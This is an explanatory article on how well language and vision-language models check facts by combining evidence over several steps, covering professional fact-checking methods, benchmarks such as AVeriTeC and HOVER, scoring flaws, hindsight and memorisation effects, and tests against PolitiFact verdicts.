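# Can language and vision-language models check facts by combining evidence over several steps?

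## What checking a claim involves and what is being asked of the models

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true and publishing the answer with the evidence for it. News agencies, newspapers and charities employ full-time fact-checkers, but far more dubious claims circulate online than they can check, and researchers have been trying for over a decade to automate parts of the job. Most recent attempts use large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose, or vision-language models, which also take images as input. Such a system receives a claim, meaning a checkable statement, with its speaker, date and place where known, and returns a verdict. Some claims can be settled with one document, but others require combining several pieces of evidence, which is called evidence synthesis. How well models do this is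 disputed, as is whether their test scores or stated confidence overstate their ability.

### How professionals check a claim

Several fact-checking organisations publish their methods. The fullest account cited here is *How we work*, by the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). *How we fact check*, by the British charity Full Fact, and *Our on-the-record sourcing* (2019), by the American newsroom PolitiFact, agree with it on most points.

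Fact-checkers first establish exactly what was claimed. AFP (2019) told the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations, that every assessment starts with a specific question. Full Fact also examines a claim's underlying assumption, because correct figures can be used to make a misleading point, and it usually asks the claimant for a source. Fact-checkers then plan the check. At AFP, an editor and a journalist discuss what evidence they will need, and the agency takes on a claim only if it expects to find enough to disprove it. PolitiFact first looks at what other fact-checkers have found, then searches the web and databases and consults experts and publications.

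Fact-checkers try to find the primary source. For a quotation, that means a recording or an official transcript; for a statistic, it means the original study, its method and, if possible, its authors. AFP requires at least two independent sources for the central claim of a check. Independence matters because ten websites that copy one press release amount to one source.

Checkers treat images separately because much false information consists of old pictures in a new context. They usually use reverse image search, giving a search engine the picture to look for earlier copies. The search fails if nobody has put the image online or the engine has not indexed it, and it can also fail if the image has been mirrored. Checkers then look at shop signs, licence plates, vegetation and architecture for clues to the place and date.

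In one of the agency's own cases, from April 2024, journalists had to combine several pieces of evidence. A video showed military vehicles on a road beside a construction site, and its caption said they were French armoured vehicles that had arrived in the Ukrainian city of Odesa. The journalists used the markings on the vehicles to work out which country they might belong to, but the markings could not show where the video was filmed. An election poster in the footage pointed to a particular town in Poland. To find the exact spot, colleagues in Warsaw contacted local officials, and people from the election campaign supplied a photograph of it.

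Finally, the checker weighs any remaining conflicts and writes up the reasoning with links so that a reader can retrace it. An editor, or at Full Fact a second researcher, reviews the text before publication.

Tests of models cover a narrower job. The model is usually given a claim that is already chosen and worded, and it can search but cannot telephone a photographer or send a colleague to a construction site. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) turned AFP's guidelines into written instructions for a model, leaving out the editorial policies and the tasks that only people can do. Full Fact, by contrast, uses AI mainly to help its staff find new claims worth checking and spot repeated ones, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

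The verdicts are narrower too. AFP lists nine ratings, among them "False", "Misleading", "Missing Context", "Altered Photo" and "Satire". Researchers usually work with three or four. AVeriTeC, a much-used collection of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, has these:

- supported: the available evidence backs the claim;
- refuted: the available evidence contradicts it;
- not enough evidence: what is available can neither verify nor refute it;
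- conflicting evidence or cherry-picking: the claim misleads because the evidence conflicts or because it omits important context.

FEVER, an older collection of claims based on Wikipedia, has only the first three. A system abstains when it answers "not enough evidence" instead of giving a decisive verdict. AFP's list of ratings has no option for abstaining because the agency does not publish a check when it cannot establish strong evidence. Similar choices by many organisations probably help explain why collections of published checks contain mostly false claims and few undecidable ones.

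### Local and global evidence, and the Acme example

Local evidence comes from a single item, such as a passage, a chart or a region of an image. To find global evidence, a reader has to consider several items together or consult sources outside the post.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, give a made-up claim as an example: "The founder of Acme was born in France." Settling it requires combining facts from three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. Each passage is local evidence, but none supports the claim by itself. The passage about Alder is also hard to find, because "France" is the only substantive word it shares with the claim and a reader wouldn't know to search for Alder before learning that Mira was born there.

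Papers use "local" and "global" in different senses. In *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), "local" means a short run of consecutive sentences and "global" means the whole text. In its example, a set of rules for a free trial, one sentence limits an extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who verify their identity, and a third sets its length at seven days. A checker that reads the whole text finds support for the claim that verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days, but one that reads two sentences at a time does not. This is close to the Acme case. In *D-SECURE* (Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh, 2026), local signs are edits inside a post, such as a swapped face or an altered word, while global truth depends on evidence from outside it. An untouched photograph with a false caption passes the local test but fails the global one. In *UNMATCH*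 (2026), the local part matches words of the claim to regions of an image, and the global part summarises the whole text and the whole picture. A paper that reports good "global reasoning" may therefore have tested something very different from a fact-checker's investigation.

How often should a system get a claim like the Acme one right? Suppose it performs each of the three steps correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, meaning that a slip at one step makes a slip at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of three correct steps is then

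0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. With five steps it would be 59%. A respectable rate per step turns into a mediocre one for the chain.

There is no particular reason to expect errors at different steps to be independent, though. Suppose a system checks 100 claims, each in three steps, and makes ten errors at each step. If all the errors fall on the same ten claims, it gets every step right for 90 claims, and if they never overlap, it does so for 70. Independent errors would give about 73, near the bottom of that range, but real errors probably cluster to some degree. When a company is obscure, both its founder and the founder's birthplace are hard to find, and a system that settles on the wrong founder will then look up the wrong person's birthplace.

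There is also some evidence that models fail to recover from their own earlier mistakes. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) tested ten open-weight (publicly downloadable) vision-language models on 3,000 items, inserting false statements about an image into the models' own written reasoning. The models often went along with the false statement although the image plainly contradicted it, even on items they solved almost every time without the inserted statement. They recovered far more often when the correcting evidence was text.

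The arithmetic leaves out the last step, drawing a conclusion from the facts. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) isolated this step with a puzzle in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*. A model saw a grid of cards, each with a price, a weight and other attributes, and had to pick a set that met every condition. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model from 2025, read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time. With eight cards on the grid, it chose a valid set 19.75% of the time, and 33.5% when it got the same facts in text form. This shows that a system can have all the facts right and still give the wrong answer. However, the puzzle is much harder than the Acme chain because it involves adding up budgets and checking compatibility, and the eight models in the study were small by late-2026 standards.

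A system can also reach the correct verdict despite an error. Suppose Mira was born in Spain, which makes the claim false. A system that mistakes someone else for the founder, and finds that this person was born in Brazil, will answer "refuted" and be marked correct. Most people were not born in France, so a system that makes an error along the way will often still reach the correct verdict on a false claim.

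### Kinds of system

The simplest system is a language model that answers using only what it absorbed in training. Asked about Acme, it either recalls something about Mira or guesses. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the closed-book setting. The paper contrasts it with an open-book setting, where the system must find passages in a large collection, and a gold-evidence setting, where it receives the passages that human annotators recorded as sufficient. A test that supplies these passages, also called reference evidence, measures only how well the system judges the claim.

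A model with search gets passages from a fixed collection or the open web before it answers. The simplest design, a single pass, uses the claim itself as the query, gives the model the best matches and stops. For Acme, that would probably find the founder but might well miss Alder. Pan and colleagues instead had one model split a claim into a short program of steps. Their example is the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. The program checks Cameron's birthplace, asks who directed the film, uses that name to check the director's birthplace and combines the two results.

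In a search agent, the model chooses which searches and other tool calls to make and when to stop. Pavlíček and colleagues built an agent that, at each step, can search, read a passage, reorder what it has collected, or finish. It can run up to six searches per claim. An agent can read that Mira was born in Alder and only then look up where Alder is. This is much closer to how a person would proceed, though the agent may not use that freedom well.

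For posts with pictures, researchers give a vision-language model the same tools that checkers use. If a real photograph of a flood has the wrong town in its caption, a model that only inspects the image has little to go on, because the photograph is unaltered. *Multimodal Climate Disinformation Detection* (2026) describes reverse image search as a way to trace where an image came from and find similar pictures on the web. DEFAME, a 2025 agent that several later studies build on, adds tools that estimate where a picture was taken. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that DEFAME has no dedicated detector for edits, so it may miss a swapped face.

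### Accuracy and macro F1

Most studies report accuracy, the share of claims that receive the correct verdict. Accuracy can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others. Of the 100 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues drew from AVeriTeC, 21 were supported, 66 were refuted, 7 lacked enough evidence and 6 had conflicting evidence. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on them.

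Macro F1 gives that program a low score. For each verdict, precision is the share of claims given that verdict that deserve it, and recall is the share of claims deserving it that receive it. F1 combines the two, and equals twice the number of claims correctly given the verdict, divided by the sum of the number given it and the number deserving it. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. The table compares the constant program with an invented system that also gets 66 claims right but uses all four verdicts.

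| Correct verdict | Claims | Always "refuted": correct | F1 | Invented system: uses of label | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 21 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 14 | 0.60 |
| Refuted | 66 | 66 | 0.80 | 52 | 44 | 0.75 |
| Not enough evidence | 7 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Conflicting | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy / macro F1 | 100 | 66% | 0.20 | 100 | 66% | 0.56 |

Published results show similar gaps between accuracy and macro F1. Chen and colleagues ran DEFAME with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 491 AVeriTeC claims and got 70.8% accuracy but a macro F1 of 43.9%. However, macro F1 gives six conflicting claims as much weight as 66 refuted ones, so two or three answers can shift the score by several points.

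Either number also depends on what the system had to do. On HOVER, a set of claims that need several Wikipedia articles to check, the best version of Pan and colleagues' system, built with models from 2021 and 2022, had a macro F1 of 75.7% on two-step claims and 66.8% on four-step claims when it was given the reference evidence. When it had to find the passages itself, it scored 70.3% and 57.7%. HOVER has only two verdicts, so random guessing would score about 50%, and 57.7% is not far above that.

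### Two senses of overestimation

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined about 24,100 written chains of reasoning on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for whether a document supports a claim, and sorted them into six strategies. The dominant strategy was to quote or match a passage that directly settles the claim. Combining information from several places was much rarer. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model can find the relevant sentence, but weak evidence that it can combine facts, for example to work out where the founder of Acme was born.

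A model can also be overconfident. For example, if it attaches 95% confidence to each of 100 verdicts and 80 turn out correct, its confidence is 15 points too high. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, and there are several ways to measure it. A model can explain its verdicts fluently and still be poorly calibrated. *SAFE-MR* (2026) points out that when vision-language models that specialise in misinformation explain their verdicts, the explanations do not establish that the models' confidence follows the quality of the evidence.

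A program can be perfectly calibrated without checking any claims. If the program that always prints "refuted" also printed "66% confident" beside each answer, its calibration on the AVeriTeC sample would be perfect.

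## Benchmark scores and why they can overstate ability

The program that always answers "refuted" scores 66% only because of the mix of verdicts in AVeriTeC. Systems that read evidence also get part of their scores from the way researchers built the tests. A model may remember from training how a news story turned out, or it may find an article written after the claim appeared. A fact-checker working on the day of the claim has neither advantage. Several audits have tried to measure how much these advantages inflate the scores.

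### From FEVER to AVeriTeC

FEVER, which James Thorne and colleagues released in 2018, set the pattern for most later benchmarks. Annotators rewrote sentences from Wikipedia as claims, some of them false. To earn full credit, a system had to find the Wikipedia sentences that bear on a claim and choose the right verdict. The test was large and tidy, but nobody had made its claims in public, and all the evidence came from Wikipedia.

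LIAR, a 2017 dataset, contained real political claims and verdicts but no evidence. MultiFC (2019) paired real claims with automatically gathered evidence, but *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) reports that much of this evidence came from the same article in which a fact-checker had announced the ruling. A model could therefore score well on MultiFC by copying the ruling.

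Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) designed *AVeriTeC* to avoid these faults. Its first version has 4,568 real claims, and annotators broke the evidence for each into questions and answers with sources on the web. One claim, from November 2020, is that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Its reference evidence has three question-answer pairs, which show that emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007, were down to 6,472 million in 2017, and rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking", which no single answer would justify.

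One annotator extracts each claim from a fact-checking article and rewords it so that it makes sense alone. A second writes questions, answers them from the article and the web, and gives a verdict. A third gives a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the verdicts differ, two new annotators repeat the work, and if they also disagree, the claim is dropped. The annotators' agreement on verdicts, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.619. This procedure gives more reliable labels, but it also removes the claims on which trained people could not agree about the evidence, and a working fact-checker cannot skip those so easily.

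### How the AVeriTeC score works

As in FEVER, a verdict earns credit only when the system has also found adequate evidence. Over N claims,

AVeriTeC score = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1(uᵢ ≥ 0.25) × 1(v̂ᵢ = vᵢ).

Here vᵢ is the correct verdict on claim i, v̂ᵢ is the system's verdict, and uᵢ is a score for its evidence. The function 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The AVeriTeC score therefore cannot exceed plain accuracy.

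To get uᵢ, a program compares every question-and-answer pair from the system with every reference pair, using METEOR, a measure of shared wording that comes from research on machine translation. It then matches the two sets one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and divides by the number of reference pairs. Only the system's first ten pairs count. Suppose there are three reference pairs, as for the greenhouse claim, and the best matches score 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05. Then

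u = (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.233,

and the system gets nothing for this claim even if its verdict is right. Now suppose it also submits a copy of its best pair, and the copy overlaps slightly more with the third reference pair, at 0.15. The evidence score rises to 0.267 and the claim counts, although the copy adds no evidence.

Repeating questions can raise a system's score slightly. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a public contest on the benchmark, reports that two extra copies of every question raised the score of the organizers' own simple system by half a point.

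A more serious fault is that shared wording is a poor measure of evidence quality. Members of 13 competing teams rated samples of the evidence. Across the 278 usable samples, u had almost no correlation (0.005) with the raters' judgement of how much of the reference evidence the system had covered. In one case the system's figures contradicted the reference figures, but the score was high because the sentences looked alike. In another the raters gave top marks on every criterion, but the score was low because the system had put the same conclusion in different words. The 2024 score could therefore overrate one system and underrate another, although human ratings ranked the teams in much the same order.

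### The 2024 and 2025 contests

The 2024 contest drew 21 submissions, and 18 beat the organisers' simple baseline system. The winner, InFact, scored 63%, compared with 11% for the baseline. It used GPT-4o to write questions, answer them from web pages and choose the verdict.

In the 2025 edition the organisers wanted systems that a small newsroom could afford and that other researchers could rerun. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report the results in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. Models had to have open weights and run on a single graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory, taking at most a minute per claim on average. Seven systems ran successfully. CTU AIC, a team from the Czech Technical University, won with 33.17%, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that Alibaba released in 2025. (A later contest in the series covers claims with images.)

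| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test claims | 2,215, up to August 2023 | 1,000, all from 2024 |
| Models | any, including GPT-4o | open weights, one processor, one minute per claim |
| Evidence | supplied pages or a search engine | supplied pages only |
| Evidence test | shared wording (METEOR), at least 0.25 | share of reference facts found (Ev2R), above 0.5 |
| Baseline | 11% | 20.23% |
| Winner | 63% | 33.17% |

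The two winning scores cannot be compared, because almost everything changed between them, including the evidence scorer. Its replacement, Ev2R, uses a language model to split the reference evidence into single facts and to judge, for each fact, whether the system's evidence supports it. The evidence score is the share of reference facts that pass:

recall = (reference facts that the system's evidence supports) / (all reference facts).

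The share of reference facts that a system covers must exceed 0.5, so with four reference facts it needs three. The new scorer agrees better with people, and its correlation with their ratings of coverage was about 0.4 on 198 samples. It probably still gives a lower score to a system that proves the same verdict from different facts, since it counts only the reference ones.

Hardware limits may not be the main reason for the fall from 63% to 33%. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced Qwen3-14B with GPT-4o in the winning system, the score dropped to 26.9%, though nobody had tuned the system for GPT-4o. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran the 2025 winner under the older scorer, using earlier AVeriTeC claims and a different collection of documents. It got 53.6%, 20 points above its official score.

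Results on numerical claims support the same conclusion. In 2024 the average system scored 0.29 on both numerical claims and claims about events. In 2025 it scored 0.16 on numerical claims and 0.30 on claims about events, and numerical claims rose from 24% to 39% of the test set. Akhtar and colleagues think the new scorer probably contributed to the gap. That would make sense, since a measure of shared wording can accept a sentence with the wrong number in it and a fact-by-fact comparison should not.

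The supplied pages make both contests easier than a search of the open web. For each claim, the organisers collected around a thousand web addresses, partly by searching for the reference questions and answers, and added the reference documents themselves. Akhtar and colleagues checked how well different searches worked on 20 claims. Searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for 6 of them, and searching with questions from a model did so for 9. Questions from human annotators worked for 16, and the full set of queries behind the supplied pages worked for 19. But the organisers also added distracting pages about similar people and events, faulty text extraction left many pages empty, and one team that used Google instead of the supplied pages still came fifth in 2024 with 48%.

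### Results by verdict

The overall scores come mostly from false claims. The table gives the AVeriTeC score for each class of claim, which requires adequate evidence as well as the right verdict.

| Correct verdict | 2024 average | 2024 winner | 2025 average | 2025 winner | 2025 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 222 |
| Refuted | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 719 |
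| Not enough evidence | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 42 |
| Conflicting | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 17 |

In 2025 no system scored above 0.1 on either of the two rare verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". The winner's scores amount to about four of the 42 claims without enough evidence and one of the 17 with conflicting evidence. When each class score is multiplied by the number of claims in that class, refuted claims make up about 86% of the winner's total. Akhtar and colleagues say that the low results on rare verdicts match those of 2024. This is true of the averages, but one 2024 team reached 0.31 on "not enough evidence" and another reached 0.21 on "conflicting evidence".

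Some teams gave up on the rare verdicts. Papelo, which came fifth in 2024, blocked its system from giving them because the model predicted them too often, and it scored zero on both. This is a sensible strategy for a contest in which about two in three claims are false, but a fact-checking service that did the same would do real harm by confidently labelling undecidable claims false.

The raters' verdicts suggest how often this happens. Before comparing a system's evidence with the reference, they decided which verdict that evidence justified. Where they judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had still answered "refuted" or "supported" in 72% of cases in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The samples are small and the raters came from rival teams, but a model that gives a firm verdict on insufficient evidence is either guessing or using something it already knew.

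### Hindsight in the evidence and in the model

Lu and Setiawan illustrate the problem of hindsight with the theory that the COVID-19 virus was made in a laboratory. In April 2020 Facebook was deleting posts that said so because it considered them false, but it allowed them again in May 2021, when more people had started to take the idea seriously. Anyone testing a model on such a claim today has to decide whether to judge the claim by what people knew then or by what they know now. Later knowledge can enter through the documents the system retrieves and through the model's training.

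In the 2024 contest, a date-format error meant that the pages supplied for some of the 1,215 newer claims included some from after the claim, among them the fact-checkers' own articles. The 1,000 older claims were unaffected. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that systems scored 0.27 on average on the older claims and 0.30 on the newer ones, with much the same ranking, and that the winner scored 0.61 and 0.64. They concluded that the error did not matter much, partly because one team that used Google instead of the supplied pages also did better on the newer claims.

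That conclusion may be slightly too favourable. Among the teams that described their systems, the 12 that used the supplied pages gained about five points on average between the halves, while the three that used Google lost just under one. CTU AIC, which relied on the supplied pages, went from 0.45 to 0.55. Three teams are too few to settle the question, and the newer claims may have been easier, but these figures fit quite well with a leak that raised some systems' scores by several points. The organisers have since removed the articles.

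Lu and Setiawan looked for a subtler version of the same problem in AVeriTeC's reference evidence. AVeriTeC records when each page was archived, not when it was published, so they recovered publication dates from web addresses and page data. They found a reliable date for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 419 of those (19%) were later than the claim, although the annotators were supposed to use only earlier material. They then gave Qwen3-14B 2,513 claims that were either supported or refuted, each with up to five pieces of evidence. The model was right 84.4% of the time with no date limit, and 78.2% of the time when they allowed only evidence dated on or before the day of the claim.

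Most of this 6.3-point gap (before rounding) is not hindsight in a strict sense. For 1,361 of the 2,513 claims, Lu and Setiawan found no evidence with an early enough date, so the model got none under the date limit. The gap on those claims was 9.0 points, which mainly reflects the difference between having some evidence and having none. On the other 1,152 claims, where the model had evidence both times, the gap was 3.1 points, or 1.4 points when spread over all 2,513 claims. Lu and Setiawan treat this as an upper bound on hindsight, because the date limit also removes old pages that have no date. The bound does not cover the 1,361 claims, where some of the 9.0 points may come from late evidence that cannot be separated from undated evidence.

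The same test on QuanTemp++, a collection of claims about numbers, showed practically no difference (0.05 points). The searches used to build the collection covered only pages from before the claim and excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites (*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, 2025). About 91% of the evidence that Qwen3-14B saw without a date limit would have met the limit anyway. The size of the effect seems to depend on how carefully people collected the evidence. However, Lu and Setiawan did not check a sample of their recovered dates by hand, and they dated the two collections by different methods.

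### What the model already knows

Keeping late documents out does not remove what a model learned in training. To test for this knowledge, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 supported or refuted AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, first as written and then with the names of people, places and other entities hidden. If the model were judging from wording and plausibility alone, hiding the names should change little. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but recall on supported claims, the share of true claims that the model called true, fell from 0.42 to 0.13, while recall on refuted claims rose from 0.85 to 0.94. The model got about 240 fewer true claims right and about 160 more false ones right. These changes partly offset each other in overall accuracy because most of the claims are false. For example, the model called the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19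 true with complete certainty, but called it false with complete certainty when the country and the disease were hidden.

Hiding names also removes information that any checker would need, so Lu and Setiawan tested an old model, GPT-2-XL, as a control. Its training text was collected by the end of 2017, before nearly all the claims. Its recall on supported claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69 when the names were hidden. A second recent model, phi-4, behaved like Qwen3-14B. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of the drop comes from remembered outcomes.

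I think the test shows clearly that the recent models rely on learned information about the names. It is much less clear that this information is hindsight. GPT-2-XL answered only 60.6% of the original claims correctly, fewer than the constant program would, so it is a poor stand-in for a capable model that has no information about the events. AVeriTeC also requires the evidence for a verdict to predate the claim, and a well-informed person could have known in 2020 that Russia had announced a vaccine. Nobody could check a claim that doesn't name the country or the disease.

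A model's memory can also help a system search for evidence. In a common technique, a model writes an imaginary document that would answer the claim, and the system then looks for real documents that resemble it. The second-placed team of 2024 and the 2025 baseline both used this technique. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) tested it on three fact-checking benchmarks and found consistent gains only where the imaginary document contained statements that followed from the reference evidence, which means the model had more or less memorized the answer already. The technique may not work for obscure or new facts, which are the ones a fact-checker most needs to find.

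### Are new claims free of the problem?

One remedy is to test models only on claims from after the end of their training data. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works, using 901 English-language claims that fact-checkers covered in the last three months of 2025. The study tested six models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 and Qwen3.5. Each model had to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. A program then extracted the evidence from this article and from the professional one and compared the two using one measure of similarity in wording and two of similarity in meaning. He and colleagues flagged a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if the similarity passed the threshold on all three measures.

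Each model flagged between 17% and 29% of these new claims, because some could be judged from older information. One claim from December 2025 was about an English town that had called off its fireworks for the sake of a walrus, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Older text could not have covered that announcement, but a model can know that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

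Each model then checked the claims with live web search, using the DEFAME agent. All six did better on the flagged claims than on the rest.

| Model | Claims flagged | Macro F1 on flagged claims | Macro F1 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 57.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0% | 56.4% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1% | 61.2% | 49.9% |
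| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3% | 57.5% | 47.2% |

The differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best macro F1 on the flagged claims but came fourth on the others. CANDY, a Chinese benchmark, also has a contamination gap.

The flags are based on similarity to the professionals' evidence, so they do not prove that a model saw anything in training. When two people judged 180 of the claims by hand, the measures of meaning matched their judgments 76% and 82% of the time. Flagged claims may also just be easier, because they concern well-documented facts. I would hesitate to call the Barron Trump case contamination, because combining a birth date with a rule about age is evidence synthesis, even if both facts come from memory. But the case doesn't test whether the model can find evidence that it doesn't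 already know.

He and colleagues also built a stricter test of 154 claims that none of the three measures flagged for any of the six models. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1, 55.9%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best accuracy, 63.6%. Since 105 of the 154 claims were false, always answering "refuted" would have given an accuracy of 68.2%, higher than any model's, but a macro F1 of only about 27%.

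### How much of the score this explains

For the models in most of these studies, hindsight and memory appear to account for only part of the benchmark scores. Lu and Setiawan's bound on the effect of late evidence is about three points. In the study by He and colleagues, the accuracy gap between flagged and unflagged claims was 5 to 11 points, but only about a fifth of the claims were flagged, so removing them would lower a model's overall accuracy by between one and just over three points.

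Evidence also makes a large difference when the model stays the same. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists plain accuracy on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, which date from 2020 or earlier. GPT-4o got 53.2% with no evidence, less than the 61% from always answering "refuted". InFact, which uses GPT-4o with the supplied pages, got 72.4%. If GPT-4o had remembered the outcomes, it should have done much better without the pages.

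The reply gets weaker as models improve. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, 63 AVeriTeC claims with no evidence, and it got 81% of them right. With the reference evidence it got 87% right, or four more claims. With pages from a simple keyword search, it did far worse than with no evidence. The sample is small, and a rough 95% interval for the 81% is 70% to 89%. Even so, if a model can answer most of the questions without evidence, they are a poor test of whether it can use evidence. For models of this kind, I would give little weight to scores on claims from before 2024, however carefully the documents were filtered.

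### Moving a system to another benchmark

A score without leakage still applies only to the kind of claim in the test. Usmanova and colleagues ran the same systems on AVeriTeC and three other collections. SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, ClimateFEVER has climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and ClimateCheck has climate claims from social media that systems must check against 394,269 scientific abstracts. The table shows macro F1 for two systems from the 2025 contest, the winner and SANCTUARY, which placed third in the official results although Usmanova and colleagues call it the runner-up. It also shows random guessing and a simple classifier that counts the words in the claim and uses no evidence.

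| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateFEVER | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Word counts, claim only | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| CTU AIC | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

SANCTUARY falls from 0.70 on SciFact to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which is below random guessing, while the word counter reaches 0.59 on ClimateCheck. The word counter's score reflects a fault in the benchmark rather than skill at checking facts. Unlike the two contest systems, it had trained on ClimateCheck's own claims, so it could learn which words tend to go with which verdict in that collection. CTU AIC's low score may also have a technical cause, since its indexing method works poorly with so many abstracts. Still, both contest systems did better on SciFact than on AVeriTeC and then fell below random guessing on ClimateCheck.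 This inconsistency matters to newsrooms because they cannot choose what kinds of claims they receive.

The ranking also depends on the measure. On the same AVeriTeC claims, SANCTUARY had higher accuracy than CTU AIC (70.9% against 60.6%) but scored lower on the 2024 version of the AVeriTeC score (22.0% against 53.6%). SANCTUARY often reached the right verdict with evidence that did not match the reference, so it may have found other good evidence or had little good evidence.

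Small differences in score between systems may mean nothing. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors, and both attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. The researchers therefore treat gaps of less than about five points as noise, although the reviewers agreed only moderately and are themselves language models. By that standard, the three most accurate systems on ClimateFEVER, at 45.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, are tied, and the third is a word counter that is given no evidence.

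## Commercial models tested against PolitiFact's verdicts

Annotators wrote the verdicts in AVeriTeC under rules that researchers created for the benchmark. Researchers can also test a model by asking it for the rating that a newsroom published. PolitiFact has rated political claims since 2007 on a six-point scale: "True", "Mostly true", "Half true", "Mostly false", "False" and "Pants on fire", which is for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous.

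DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to reproduce these ratings. In 2023 PolitiFact had already tested ChatGPT on 40 claims it had fact-checked and concluded that it was not yet reliable. That year Hoes, Altay and Bermeo tested ChatGPT on about 12,000 PolitiFact claims, and it was right 72% of the time when choosing only between true and false, according to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025). It did much worse on the six-point scale, getting 10% of the "True" claims right and 47% of the "Mostly true" ones. Quelle and Bovet (2024) added a Google search, which improved the true-or-false results but left the six-point results erratic.

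### The experiment

OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released the 15 models in 2024 and early 2025. DeVerna and colleagues collected PolitiFact's claims up to October 2024 and compared all the models on 6,137 of them. Each model was given the claim and the name of whoever made it, and chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not enough information". Some models had to answer from memory. Others had their company's web search or a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering.

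DeVerna and colleagues then repeated the test with summaries of PolitiFact articles in the prompt. GPT-3.5 had written a one-paragraph summary of each of 24,451 articles, and a program selected the three, six or nine most similar to the claim. The table gives macro F1 for ten of the models, and the last column gives the scores with six summaries. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have separate search versions, whose scores appear in the search column.

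| Model | From memory | With web search | With summaries, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
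| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |

Answering from memory, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o rated 27% of the claims correctly. A program that always answered "False" would have got 31% right, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08. Search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score, while both Gemini models did slightly worse with it. The summaries raised almost every model to between 0.8 and 0.9, and GPT-4o with both search and summaries reached 0.92, the highest score in the study.

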